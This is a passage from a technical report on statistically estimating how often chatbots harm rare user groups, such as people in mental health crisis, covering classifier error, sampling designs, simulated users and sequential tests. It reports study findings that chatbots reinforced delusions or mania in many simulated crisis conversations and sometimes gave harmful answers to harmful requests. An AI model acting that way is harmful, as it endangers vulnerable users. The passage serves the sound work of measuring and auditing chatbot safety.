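The 0.15% for suicide covers users with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one column. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the shares into numbers of users. Of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million had conversations with explicit suicidal indicators.

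OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially. In a footnote, it explained that its systems have to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one.

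OpenAI did not say how accurate its detection was, or whether it had corrected the shares for errors. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users that a classifier flagged, a false positive rate of 0.035% would mean that half of the flagged users were false alarms. If there were no false alarms but the classifier found only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%. An interval based only on the number of users sampled would not account for either kind of error.

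The announcement gives no confidence intervals for any of these figures, including the shares of users, the reductions and the clinicians' comparisons. It omits the number of real conversations used to calculate the reductions. If the clinicians' 677 responses were independent and split evenly between the two models, and clinicians rated 40% of GPT-4o's responses undesirable, the 95% interval around the 39% reduction would run from roughly 23% to 51%. If they rated 20% undesirable, it would run from roughly 13% to 57%.

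The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. If each response has a correct label and clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate for good and bad responses, this agreement means each clinician is right 82% to 87% of the time. That accuracy would be far too low for estimating a harm rate of 0.1%. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, and clinicians would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

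The size of the improvement depends on the test. For psychosis and mania, the automated results imply that noncompliant responses fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The reduction was 65% in real use and 39% according to the clinicians. These figures differ partly because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. The tests also used different conversations, and OpenAI says error rates on its difficult test sets do not represent average use.

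Labelling errors could make the 65% too low or too high. Suppose an update lowers a true harm rate from 5% to 1%, a reduction of 80%. With a judge that has r = 90% and f = 1%, the measured rate would fall from 5.45% to 1.89%, a reduction of only 65%. The improvement could also look too large, because OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. Training may therefore remove the failures that its measurements can detect faster than the ones they miss.

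OpenAI also published no absolute rate of noncompliant responses in real use. A 65% reduction would leave the rate at 3.5% if it started at 10%, or at 0.35% if it started at 1%. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the rate for people in a crisis is below any particular limit.

### Later figures

OpenAI has since reported further improvements, but they are hard to compare with the 2025 figures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. The announcement gives no starting rates, intervals or new estimates of how many users are affected. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses, which would cut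 failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters.

An outside evaluation from August 2026 reports absolute rates. Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

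Simulation removes errors in group membership because the researchers decide which users are in crisis. Errors in labelling harm remain because automated judges scored the conversations, although Transluce checked the judges against human labels. Each model variant had on average about four conversations with each of the 157 simulated users, so the effective sample size is probably smaller than the number of conversations. Transluce used anonymized data on how people use ChatGPT and Claude to make the simulated users more realistic, but many were difficult cases by design, so the rates are not estimates of how often real users in a crisis receive such responses.

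### The privacy cost of labelling people

To measure harm to people in a crisis, a company has to infer something about the health of everyone who uses the service. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the classifier in the running example would flag about 190,000, more than half of them from people outside the group. Each false alarm may leave a record that suggests a mental health problem the person does not have.

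People also need to read some of the conversations to check the labels. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can contain sensitive personal information. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A good classifier can considerably reduce the number of private conversations people have to read compared with random sampling, although about 332 of the 631 conversations flagged in the certification test above would come from people outside the group.

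A wrong label matters more when the company acts on it. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT's teen mode switches on when users give an age under 18 or the system infers that they may be that young. The mode restricts conversations on sensitive topics. Suppose 5% of a billion weekly users are minors, and an age classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The classifier would flag 45 million minors and 47.5 million adults. Asking for proof of age would correct many of these mistakes, but the company would then hold even more personal data.

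Pinterest keeps measurement separate from enforcement. Its measurement labels apply to content, not users, and trigger no action against anyone. They are stored in tables with restricted access and limited retention. This is harder for a chatbot, because the content is often a private conversation about the user. OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of risk, also carry information from one conversation into another. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

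Such limits also restrict what a developer can measure. A developer can calculate a harm rate per conversation without recording who the users were, but a rate per user requires linking each person's conversations. To find harm that builds up over several weeks, the developer would have to keep those links for at least that long.

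## Sampling designs that reach rare subgroups

When a developer samples conversations at random, almost all of the conversations they label come from people outside the subgroup. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the conversations into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. If the subgroup in the running example is one stratum, the developer can draw 299 of its conversations instead of drawing 299,000 from the whole service and hoping enough of them belong to the group. To get the overall harm rate, the developer weights each stratum's rate by its true share of conversations.

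Neyman allocation, the usual rule for dividing labels among strata, gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. Each stratum receives labels in proportion to its share s times the standard deviation of its scores, √(h(1 − h)), where h is its harm rate. In the running example, the subgroup has a share of 0.1% and a harm rate of 5%, so this product is 0.000218. For everyone else, with a harm rate of 0.1%, it is 0.0316. The subgroup therefore gets 0.69% of the labels, or about 69 out of 10,000.

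These 69 conversations are seven times as many as random sampling would provide, but far too few to support a claim about the group. Even if all of them were harmless, the upper bound on the group's rate of harmful conversations would be 4.2%. The table compares four ways to divide 10,000 labels.

| Allocation | Subgroup labels | Standard error, subgroup's rate | Standard error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
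| In proportion to share | 10 | 6.9 points | 0.032 points |
| Neyman | 69 | 2.6 points | 0.032 points |
| A fifth to the subgroup | 2,000 | 0.49 points | 0.035 points |
| Half to the subgroup | 5,000 | 0.31 points | 0.045 points |

Compared with proportional sampling, giving the subgroup a fifth of the labels makes the overall estimate only about 9% less precise, which seems an acceptable loss for a usable estimate of the group's rate. Neyman allocation also requires guessing the harm rates in advance. A developer who wrongly assumed that the subgroup was as safe as everyone else would give it ten labels, probably too few to reveal the mistake.

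### Screening before labelling

Stratification works only if the developer knows each conversation's stratum before drawing the sample. That is realistic for language or country, but nobody knows in advance which conversations involve a crisis. *Two-phase sampling* deals with this by running a low-compute classifier on many conversations and using the results to choose which ones to label carefully.

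Suppose the developer screens a million conversations with the classifier from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The developer labels every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest, about 11,900 in total. The labels record whether each conversation belongs to the subgroup and whether it is harmful.

| | Conversations | From the subgroup | Harmful, from the subgroup | Chance of selection | Weight |
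|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,899 | 900 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Unflagged | 998,101 | 100 | 5 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

Each sampled conversation's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, and statisticians call an estimate built from such weights a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. An unflagged conversation appears in one sample out of 100 and counts 100 times when it does, so on average it counts once. The developer estimates the subgroup's harm rate by dividing the total weight of its harmful conversations by the total weight of all its conversations. Flagged conversations can make up much of the sample without biasing the result, because each one has a low weight.

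The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for a random sample of the same size. About 91% of the remaining variance comes from the 100 members of the group that the classifier missed, five of which are harmful. In 95% of samples, none of those five is included, and the estimate is usually between 4% and 5%. The other 5% of samples include at least one, which counts as 100 harmful conversations and raises the estimate to around 13%.

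These estimates are right on average, but a typical sample can still mislead. Suppose the classifier misses 25 of the group's 50 harmful conversations. In 78% of samples, the developer will find none of those 25, so the estimated harm rate will be about 2.5%, half the true figure, and the calculated interval will be too narrow.

A developer can reduce this problem by using the classifier's score instead of a single cutoff. Suppose a looser cutoff would flag another 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 missed members. Labelling half of these 10,000 conversations and one in 200 of the rest takes about the same number of labels and reduces the standard error from 2.3 to 1.6 points.

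Certification is harder. If the developer labels about 10,000 unflagged conversations and finds no harm to the group, up to about 300 per million could still be harmful, or 30% of the group's conversations. Ruling out ten per million, or 1% of the group's conversations, would require labeling about 299,000 unflagged conversations and finding no harm, as many as a random sample of the whole service would need. Two-phase sampling therefore reduces the labeling needed for certification only if the developer has other evidence that the classifier rarely misses the group's harmful conversations. Testing the classifier on conversations from people already known to belong to the group could provide some of that evidence.

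### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling for its daily estimates of rule-breaking content. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, each post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

The risk score comes from the company's existing safety models and affects which posts enter the sample, but not how the system labels them. The constant gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection. Posts without a score receive the day's median score, so new content isn't left out. This method increased the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone.

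Relying too heavily on the risk score to select posts can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling by the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Sampling by the score's fourth power raised the share to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few posts with a tiny chance of selection had enormous weights and dominated the estimate.

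To detect this problem, Pinterest monitors an effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With the fourth power, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual sample, or roughly 100 labels. By the same formula, if the developer in the two-phase example labels all 900 flagged members and finds one unflagged member with a weight of 100, those 901 conversations have an effective sample size of about 92.

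When the simulation used less accurate risk scores, the estimates remained unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. They widened because the sample contained fewer violations, while the effective sample size hardly changed. Pinterest therefore tracks the number of violations as well as the effective sample size.

Pinterest can use one daily sample to compare many countries and parts of its site, because a single label covers everyone who saw the post. Chatbot developers don't have this advantage, because a conversation usually has one user, and a reply that is safe for that person may be dangerous for someone else. A small subgroup therefore needs its own labels.

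### Samples with unknown selection chances

Weighting works only when the developer knows every conversation's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. A sample that meets these conditions is a *probability sample*. Conversations that reach a reviewer through complaints or automated flags are usually not a probability sample.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested what happens when an analyst ignores unequal sampling probabilities. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated different language models' responses from 1 to 100 and chose the ones they preferred. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and rejected responses 54.1. They drew samples in which rejected responses were almost twice as likely to appear as chosen ones, then analysed the samples as if every response had been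 equally likely to appear.

The estimated satisfaction was too low. Adding more labels only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so the intervals contained the true value far less often than the intended 95%. Prediction-powered inference would not have fixed this either, because the human-labelled sample it relies on was biased.

In the sample with 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was selected was only about 0.03. According to a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, the bias equals this correlation times √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations, where f is the fraction of the population in the sample. Here the bias is about 0.13 standard deviations, so the roughly 3,400 labels estimate average satisfaction about as accurately as 63 random ones would.

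If the analyst had known that chosen responses were 0.54 times as likely to be selected, they could have removed the bias by giving each one a weight of 1.85. Nobody knows the corresponding number for complaints, and it probably differs between groups, since people who welcome a harmful reply don't want to report it. Dobi and colleagues note that some Pinterest users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. The researchers found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the prevalence of violations.

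Suppose that, in the running example, users in the subgroup report one in 1,000 of their harmful conversations and other users report one in 100. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the company would receive about five reports from the subgroup and 999 from everyone else. The subgroup would account for 0.5% of reports but 4.8% of harmful conversations. Incident databases have the same problem, and they also lack a denominator.

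Complaints are still useful for finding failures. A developer can also include them in a two-phase sample by reviewing every reported conversation, each with a weight of one, and a random sample of the unreported ones. The reports then help find harmful conversations without determining the estimated rate.

### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Sometimes the rare event is the model's response rather than the type of user. A model may answer the same message safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful response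 to 74% of them.

Ordinary sampling requires many responses to estimate such small probabilities. If the chance of a harmful response is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 responses will contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. *Importance sampling* instead draws responses from an altered version of the model that is more likely to produce harmful output. It then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. As in two-phase sampling, the weights correct for the oversampling.

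With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. It also still depends on an automated judge to identify harm.

This method requires fewer responses per message, but a developer still needs just as many different messages from the subgroup. When the researchers had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful response sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one message from a person in crisis may therefore be a poor guide to how the model would respond to someone else who describes the same problem differently. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of single messages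 and suggest extending the method to ordinary user prompts and longer conversations.

### Hand-built tests and simulated users

A developer who can't find enough real conversations can write test cases or have a language model play the users. This provides as many conversations as the budget allows, and nobody in a real crisis receives an untested reply. But the harm rate applies only to the invented users. If 100,000 independent simulated conversations contain no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.003% for conversations generated in the same way. If a tenth of the subgroup's real conversations are unlike anything in the simulation, the group's true harm rate could still be 10%.

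People who build such tests generally don't try to choose representative cases. Kempermann and colleagues kept only the three best profiles for each topic and level of vulnerability, which they say are not a representative sample of users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated user profiles designed to cover a range of difficult situations rather than to match real patients. Choosing cases this way is sensible for finding failures, as with the difficult cases in OpenAI's offline tests, but the results can't show how often the failures happen.

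*SimAI* (2026) simulated 42 vulnerable users in long conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The results may count as only 42 independent trials, however many conversations each simulated user has, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures could be as high as 6.9%. The paper reports failures similar to those psychologists had found by playing vulnerable users themselves, but leaves checking the results against real conversations to future work.

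Realism is hard to judge from transcripts. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, points out that there is no clear standard for comparison. Clinicians know what therapy sessions sound like, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

### Comparisons with real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

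The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants using the same chatbots. Real people often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion. The simulation was also a poor guide to which cases real participants would find difficult. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another at choosing the right care, real participants did only two to three points better, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real performance across scenarios.

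Each simulated case ran ten times with each chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, the simulated patient chose the right kind of care in all ten runs or in none. The 300 conversations therefore provided little more information than 30 would have. The human participants were acting out written scenarios, so people who are actually ill or frightened could differ from the simulation even more.

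*The Average Patient* (2026) examined this lack of variety in simulated psychiatric patients by comparing 17 models' answers to symptom questionnaires with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The real respondents differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients did. On a depression questionnaire, the models marked a given symptom as absent at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. The simulated patients tended to have nearly every symptom at a moderate level, rather than some severely and others not at all.

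Even with more detailed prompts or larger models, no setup reproduced more than 57% of the real variation. Giving the model a real person's symptoms to put into words worked better, restoring half to two thirds of the variation in simulated interviews. The study did not measure harmful replies, but a simulation full of average patients could easily miss a chatbot failure that occurs only with an unusual combination of symptoms, such as severe insomnia and racing thoughts in someone who feels wonderful.

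Comparisons between simulated and real patients may be imperfect when real clinical data are private. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression wrote overly long messages with an unusually varied vocabulary, but the human conversations it used for comparison came from crowd workers and actors.

Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people.

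A simulator can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries ask an AI agent to handle shopping requests such as returns. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with real and simulated users. Among participants in the United States, the gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%).

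The differences between countries are less certain. Among adults under 35, the gap was 18.9 points in India and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Each of these groups had only about 40 participants, who completed four tasks apiece. With so few people, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly seven points even with a perfect simulator.

None of these studies tests whether chatbots harm real people in crisis as often as they harm simulated ones. *DelusionEval* (2026) avoids simulated users by testing chatbots on real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain long, highly personal conversations that may be hard to simulate. However, these people were included because they reported harm, and the paper warns that they may not represent other users. Even if they were a random sample of people with similar experiences,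 and a chatbot did well with all 18, the upper bound on its failure rate among such people would still be 15%.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with an AI built for mental health support. An automated judge flagged possible problems, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations. The AI had offered crisis resources in every case of suicide risk that the clinicians confirmed, but it had not intervened in three conversations about self-harm. The paper concludes that simulated tests may misestimate safety in real use. Its results could be too favourable, because the clinicians would not have seen any crisis that the judge missed.

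## Adaptive sampling and stopping early

The sample sizes so far assume that the developer decides how many conversations to label, and from which groups, before labelling any. In practice, people stop when the answer seems clear, and they label more conversations from a group that looks bad. Stopping based on the results raises the chance of a false conclusion, even if all the data come from one group. Using the results to choose which groups to sample also changes which population the data describe.

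### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

If a group's harm rate is exactly 1%, a test of 299 conversations has a 5% chance of certifying it. Extending the test to 473 conversations after one failure raises that chance to 7.6%. The extra 2.6 percentage points are the chance of exactly one harmful conversation among the first 299 (15.0%) times the chance of none in the next 174 (17.4%). Checking again at 628, 773 and 913 conversations, with two, three and four failures allowed respectively, raises the total to 9.3%, 10.7% and 11.8%.

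Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test at equally spaced points also raises its false-positive rate. *Sequential Analysis* cites 1969 calculations by the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues, in which a 5% rate grows to 14.2% after five checks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

A developer who knows in advance how many times they will look at the data can use a stricter significance threshold each time. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a scenario in which ten looks raise the error rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. McPherson insisted that investigators fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. That is reasonable for a clinical trial, but someone monitoring a live chatbot rarely knows how many times they will check.

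### Building an e-process by hand

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid no matter when the analyst stops collecting data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis in a game where nobody can expect to make money if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

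Suppose the developer wants to reject the hypothesis that the group's harm rate is at least 1%, and guesses that the true rate is 0.2%. A safe conversation has a probability of 0.998 under the guess and 0.99 at the limit, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. A harmful one multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1.

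At higher rates it is below 1, so the bet is never favourable while the hypothesis is true, and no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1. The wealth can therefore reach 20 at most one time in twenty, because otherwise a gambler who stopped there would have an expected wealth above 1. This means the developer can certify the group as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of certifying it wrongly, however many times they check the results.

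Since 1.00808^373 is just over 20, certification takes 373 conversations if all of them are safe. Each harmful conversation divides the evidence by five, and it takes about 200 more safe ones to make up for that.

| Harmful conversations so far | Conversations needed, fixed test | Conversations needed, e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |
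| 4 | 913 | 1,177 |

The developer must choose one row in advance for the fixed test, but with the e-process they can use whichever row they reach first. If the true rate is 0.2%, a fixed test of 299 conversations has only a 55% chance of certifying the group. The e-process is almost certain to certify it eventually, finishing after 373 conversations 47% of the time and after about 620 conversations on average.

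The e-process needs the 74 extra conversations because it can still succeed after a harmful one. If the developer guessed a true rate of zero instead of 0.2%, each safe conversation would multiply the evidence by 1/0.99, and 299 in a row would be enough. But one harmful conversation would multiply the evidence by zero, and no later result could restore it. The fixed zero-failure test is in effect an e-process with a guessed rate of zero.

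A poor guess wastes data but does not invalidate the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the losses from harmful conversations roughly cancel the gains from safe ones, and the test could run for many thousands of conversations. The developer can waste less data by updating the guess as results come in, as long as each bet is based only on earlier conversations.

The guarantee also requires that, if the hypothesis is true, each conversation has at least a 1% chance of being harmful given everything the developer has already seen. Correlated conversations with the same person can violate this, so the developer should again sample only one per person. After a model update, the developer should start a new test.

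Bayesian methods offer another way to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends stopping an evaluation when the estimate is precise enough for its purpose, and points out that, given the data and the prior, Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the reason for stopping. However, this doesn't control how often a group whose true rate is at the limit passes. With a flat prior, a developer who stops at a 95% probability that the rate is below 1% would need 298 conversations with no failures, or 472 with one, almost the same numbers as in the fixed tests. A developer who checked repeatedly would therefore certify a group at the limit much more than 5% of the time. For a public certificate, the e-process gives the more relevant guarantee.

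### Stopping for either answer

A developer should also be able to stop early when a group is failing, which means rejecting the hypothesis that its harm rate is at most 1%. If the developer guesses that the rate is 5%, each harmful conversation multiplies the evidence by 5 and each safe one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Three harmful conversations are enough to reject the hypothesis if they all occur within the first 47. For the subgroup in the running example, whose true rate is 5%, this test would take about 90 conversations on average.

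The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, uses one running likelihood ratio with two boundaries. In the certification example, the developer would still certify the group if the ratio reached 20, but would stop without certifying it if the ratio fell to about 0.21, which is Wald's approximation of the lower boundary for a test with 80% power. The lower boundary makes the test shorter, but a single harmful conversation among the first seven would end the test immediately without certification.

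If the true rate is 0.2%, this SPRT takes about 500 conversations on average and has 89% power. A fixed test of 628 conversations has 87% power, so the SPRT uses about 20% fewer conversations on average. For a group that never has a harmful conversation, the SPRT always stops at 373, which is 41% fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar figure for tests of dangerous capabilities, with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The SPRT still needs a generous budget, because an unlucky test can take longer than the fixed one.

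### Comparing groups while the data arrive

The betting method for group comparisons comes from Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. At each step the auditor takes one result from each group and multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (Y₁ − Y₀).

Here Y₁ and Y₀ are the two results, and λ is the size and direction of the bet. The auditor must choose λ before seeing the two results. If the groups have the same average, the expected multiplier is 1. In this method, the auditor uses earlier results to choose λ between −0.5 and 0.5, and reports a difference when the wealth reaches 20.

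In the running example, suppose Y₁ is 1 when a conversation from the subgroup is harmful and Y₀ is 1 when a conversation from everyone else is. With λ at its maximum of 0.5, each harmful subgroup conversation multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so eight are enough if the other group has none. At a harm rate of 5%, that takes about 160 pairs, or somewhat more because λ starts at zero. A developer who already knows that everyone else's rate is 0.1% can use a more specific bet. If the developer tests whether the subgroup's rate is at most 0.1% and guesses that it is 5%, each harmful conversation multiplies the wealth by 50, so one is enough if it appears within the first 19 conversations.

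Chugg and colleagues tested their betting method on models trained with credit, census and health insurance data. For comparison, they ran an ordinary permutation test after every batch of results. Without a correction for the repeated tests, its false positive rate was far too high. Halving the significance threshold for each new batch fixed this, but the test then usually took longer than betting to find a real difference. Betting, unlike the corrected permutation test, also kept its error guarantee when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

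The method can also be set to ignore differences smaller than a chosen tolerance, but it then needs more data when the true difference is only slightly larger than that tolerance. *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access* (2026) finds that access to a model's internal scores can greatly reduce the number of queries needed for some fairness measures, but helps little when the system is close to the threshold. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives a similar test for comparing model versions, which controls false alarms and will detect a change given enough of the new model's responses.

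### Choosing which group to sample next

If a developer checks several groups, dividing labels evenly among them can waste many labels on safe groups. Statisticians call the choice of which group to label next a *bandit problem*, after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. A common solution is to calculate an upper confidence bound on each group's harm rate and label the next conversation from the group with the highest bound. In an invented example, the developer has labelled 60 conversations from three groups.

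| Group | Labelled | Harmful | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Burmese speakers | 20 | 1 | 5% | 21.6% |
| People in crisis | 10 | 0 | 0% | 25.9% |

The next label goes to people in crisis. No harm has appeared in that group, but the developer has labeled so few of its conversations that its harm rate could be the highest. If the next three conversations are safe, the group's bound falls to 23.8%, then 22.1%, then 20.6%. Burmese speakers then have the highest bound, so the developer labels one of their conversations. If it is harmful, their bound rises to 27.1% and they get the next label too. If that conversation and the next are both safe, their bound falls to 19.8% and the developer goes back to labeling conversations from people in crisis.

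The choice of bound matters when harm is rare. A standard version of the rule adds √(2 ln t / n) to each group's observed rate, where t is the total number of labels and n is the number from that group. In the example, this would add 52, 64 and 90 percentage points to the three rates. Differences of a few points between the observed rates would then hardly affect which group the rule picks next, so it would spread the labels almost evenly.

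Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, use a different rule, Thompson sampling, to find serious mistakes by an AI airline agent. For each of 70 scenarios, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution over the failure rate. Before each trial, the evaluator draws a random failure rate from every distribution, multiplies it by a score for how much a failure would matter, and runs the scenario with the highest result. The score ranges from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. After the trial, the evaluator uses the outcome to update that scenario's distribution. The full version also predicts failure rates for untested scenarios from features such as whether a payment is involved.

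The researchers replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent based on GPT-4o. With a budget of 50 trials, the full method found 86% of the importance-weighted failures that a perfectly informed evaluator could have found. Spreading trials evenly found 25%. A simpler rule, which ranked scenarios by importance times observed failure rate and occasionally chose one at random, found 82%. With 700 trials, spreading them evenly found 81%, and all the adaptive methods found more than 99%.

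These results may not carry over to rare harms. The paper's cost figures imply that over 40% of evenly allocated trials failed, so the evaluator quickly learned which scenarios were bad. In the running example, by contrast, a sample of 20 conversations from the failing subgroup has a 36% chance of containing no harm. The paper also counts each repeat of a known failure in the method's favor, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures need not mean finding more kinds of failure.

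### An audit that searches for a failing group

The developer may not know which groups to list. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies an auditor who looks for a failing group while labelling cases. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a performance threshold in every subgroup above a minimum size, set at 5% of cases in the paper's experiments. If the null is true, no choice of subgroup gives the auditor a favourable bet, so the auditor can switch subgroups freely and combine all the results in one e-process.

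A neural network predicts the system's performance on each case, and the auditor retrains it after every label. If the network predicts that some group of the minimum size is below the threshold, the auditor samples from the worst such group. Otherwise the auditor explores the half of the population with the lowest confidence bounds on performance, which is the same idea as choosing the highest upper bound on harm.

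The paper compares four e-processes. The simplest uses a fixed guess for the failing group's performance, and another updates that guess after each label. The other two modify these by spreading the initial stake over many possible starting times, because an auditor who takes a while to find the failing group would otherwise lose most of the stake early on.

In the first experiment, the researchers took 448 difficult science questions and simulated whether an AI system answered them correctly. The threshold was 85% accuracy, and in the most severe case accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40%. They ran each method 100 times with up to 250 labels. The second experiment used real results from a system that extracts 28 categories of social information, such as housing and mental health needs, from clinical notes. The system was 88% accurate overall, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%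 across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold.

| Strategy | How it chose cases | Power to find the failing group |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Evenly across known groups | Low |
| Pre-learned | With a model trained on 30 earlier labels and then fixed | Low |
| Adaptive | With a model retrained after every label | Substantially higher |
| Oracle | With perfect knowledge of the failing group | Highest |

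Among the adaptive methods, the e-process that updated its guess and spread its stake had the highest power in both experiments. Updating the guess generally helped, but spreading the stake made little difference when the guess was fixed. The oracle could finish with 15 to 25 labels in the first experiment. In the second, the adaptive auditor learned to sample categories with lower accuracy more often (rank correlation −0.84).

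This speed depends on failures being common. If a group answers 40% of questions correctly and the threshold is 85%, each wrong answer can multiply the evidence by four (0.60/0.15), and most answers in the sample are wrong. In the running example, only one conversation in twenty is harmful, so the test against a 1% limit takes about 90 conversations even if the developer samples only from the right group.

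The minimum size is a bigger obstacle. The subgroup in the running example has a share of 0.1%, so it could make up at most a fiftieth of a group with a 5% share. If the other members were ordinary users, the larger group's harm rate would be only about 0.2%. An audit with the study's minimum size and a 1% limit could therefore correctly pass the system even though the subgroup's harm rate was 5%. The developer could lower the minimum to 0.1%, but the auditor would then have to recognize a much smaller group among the unlabelled conversations.

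One of the experiments also doesn't match the theory. The guarantee assumes that each case is a random draw from a group of at least the minimum size, but according to the paper's appendix, the auditor in the science experiment usually took the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This procedure could raise a false alarm, because a system could meet the threshold in every large group and still fail on a few questions. The simulations without a failing group would not have revealed the problem, because every category in them met the threshold.

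### Why adaptive averages are biased

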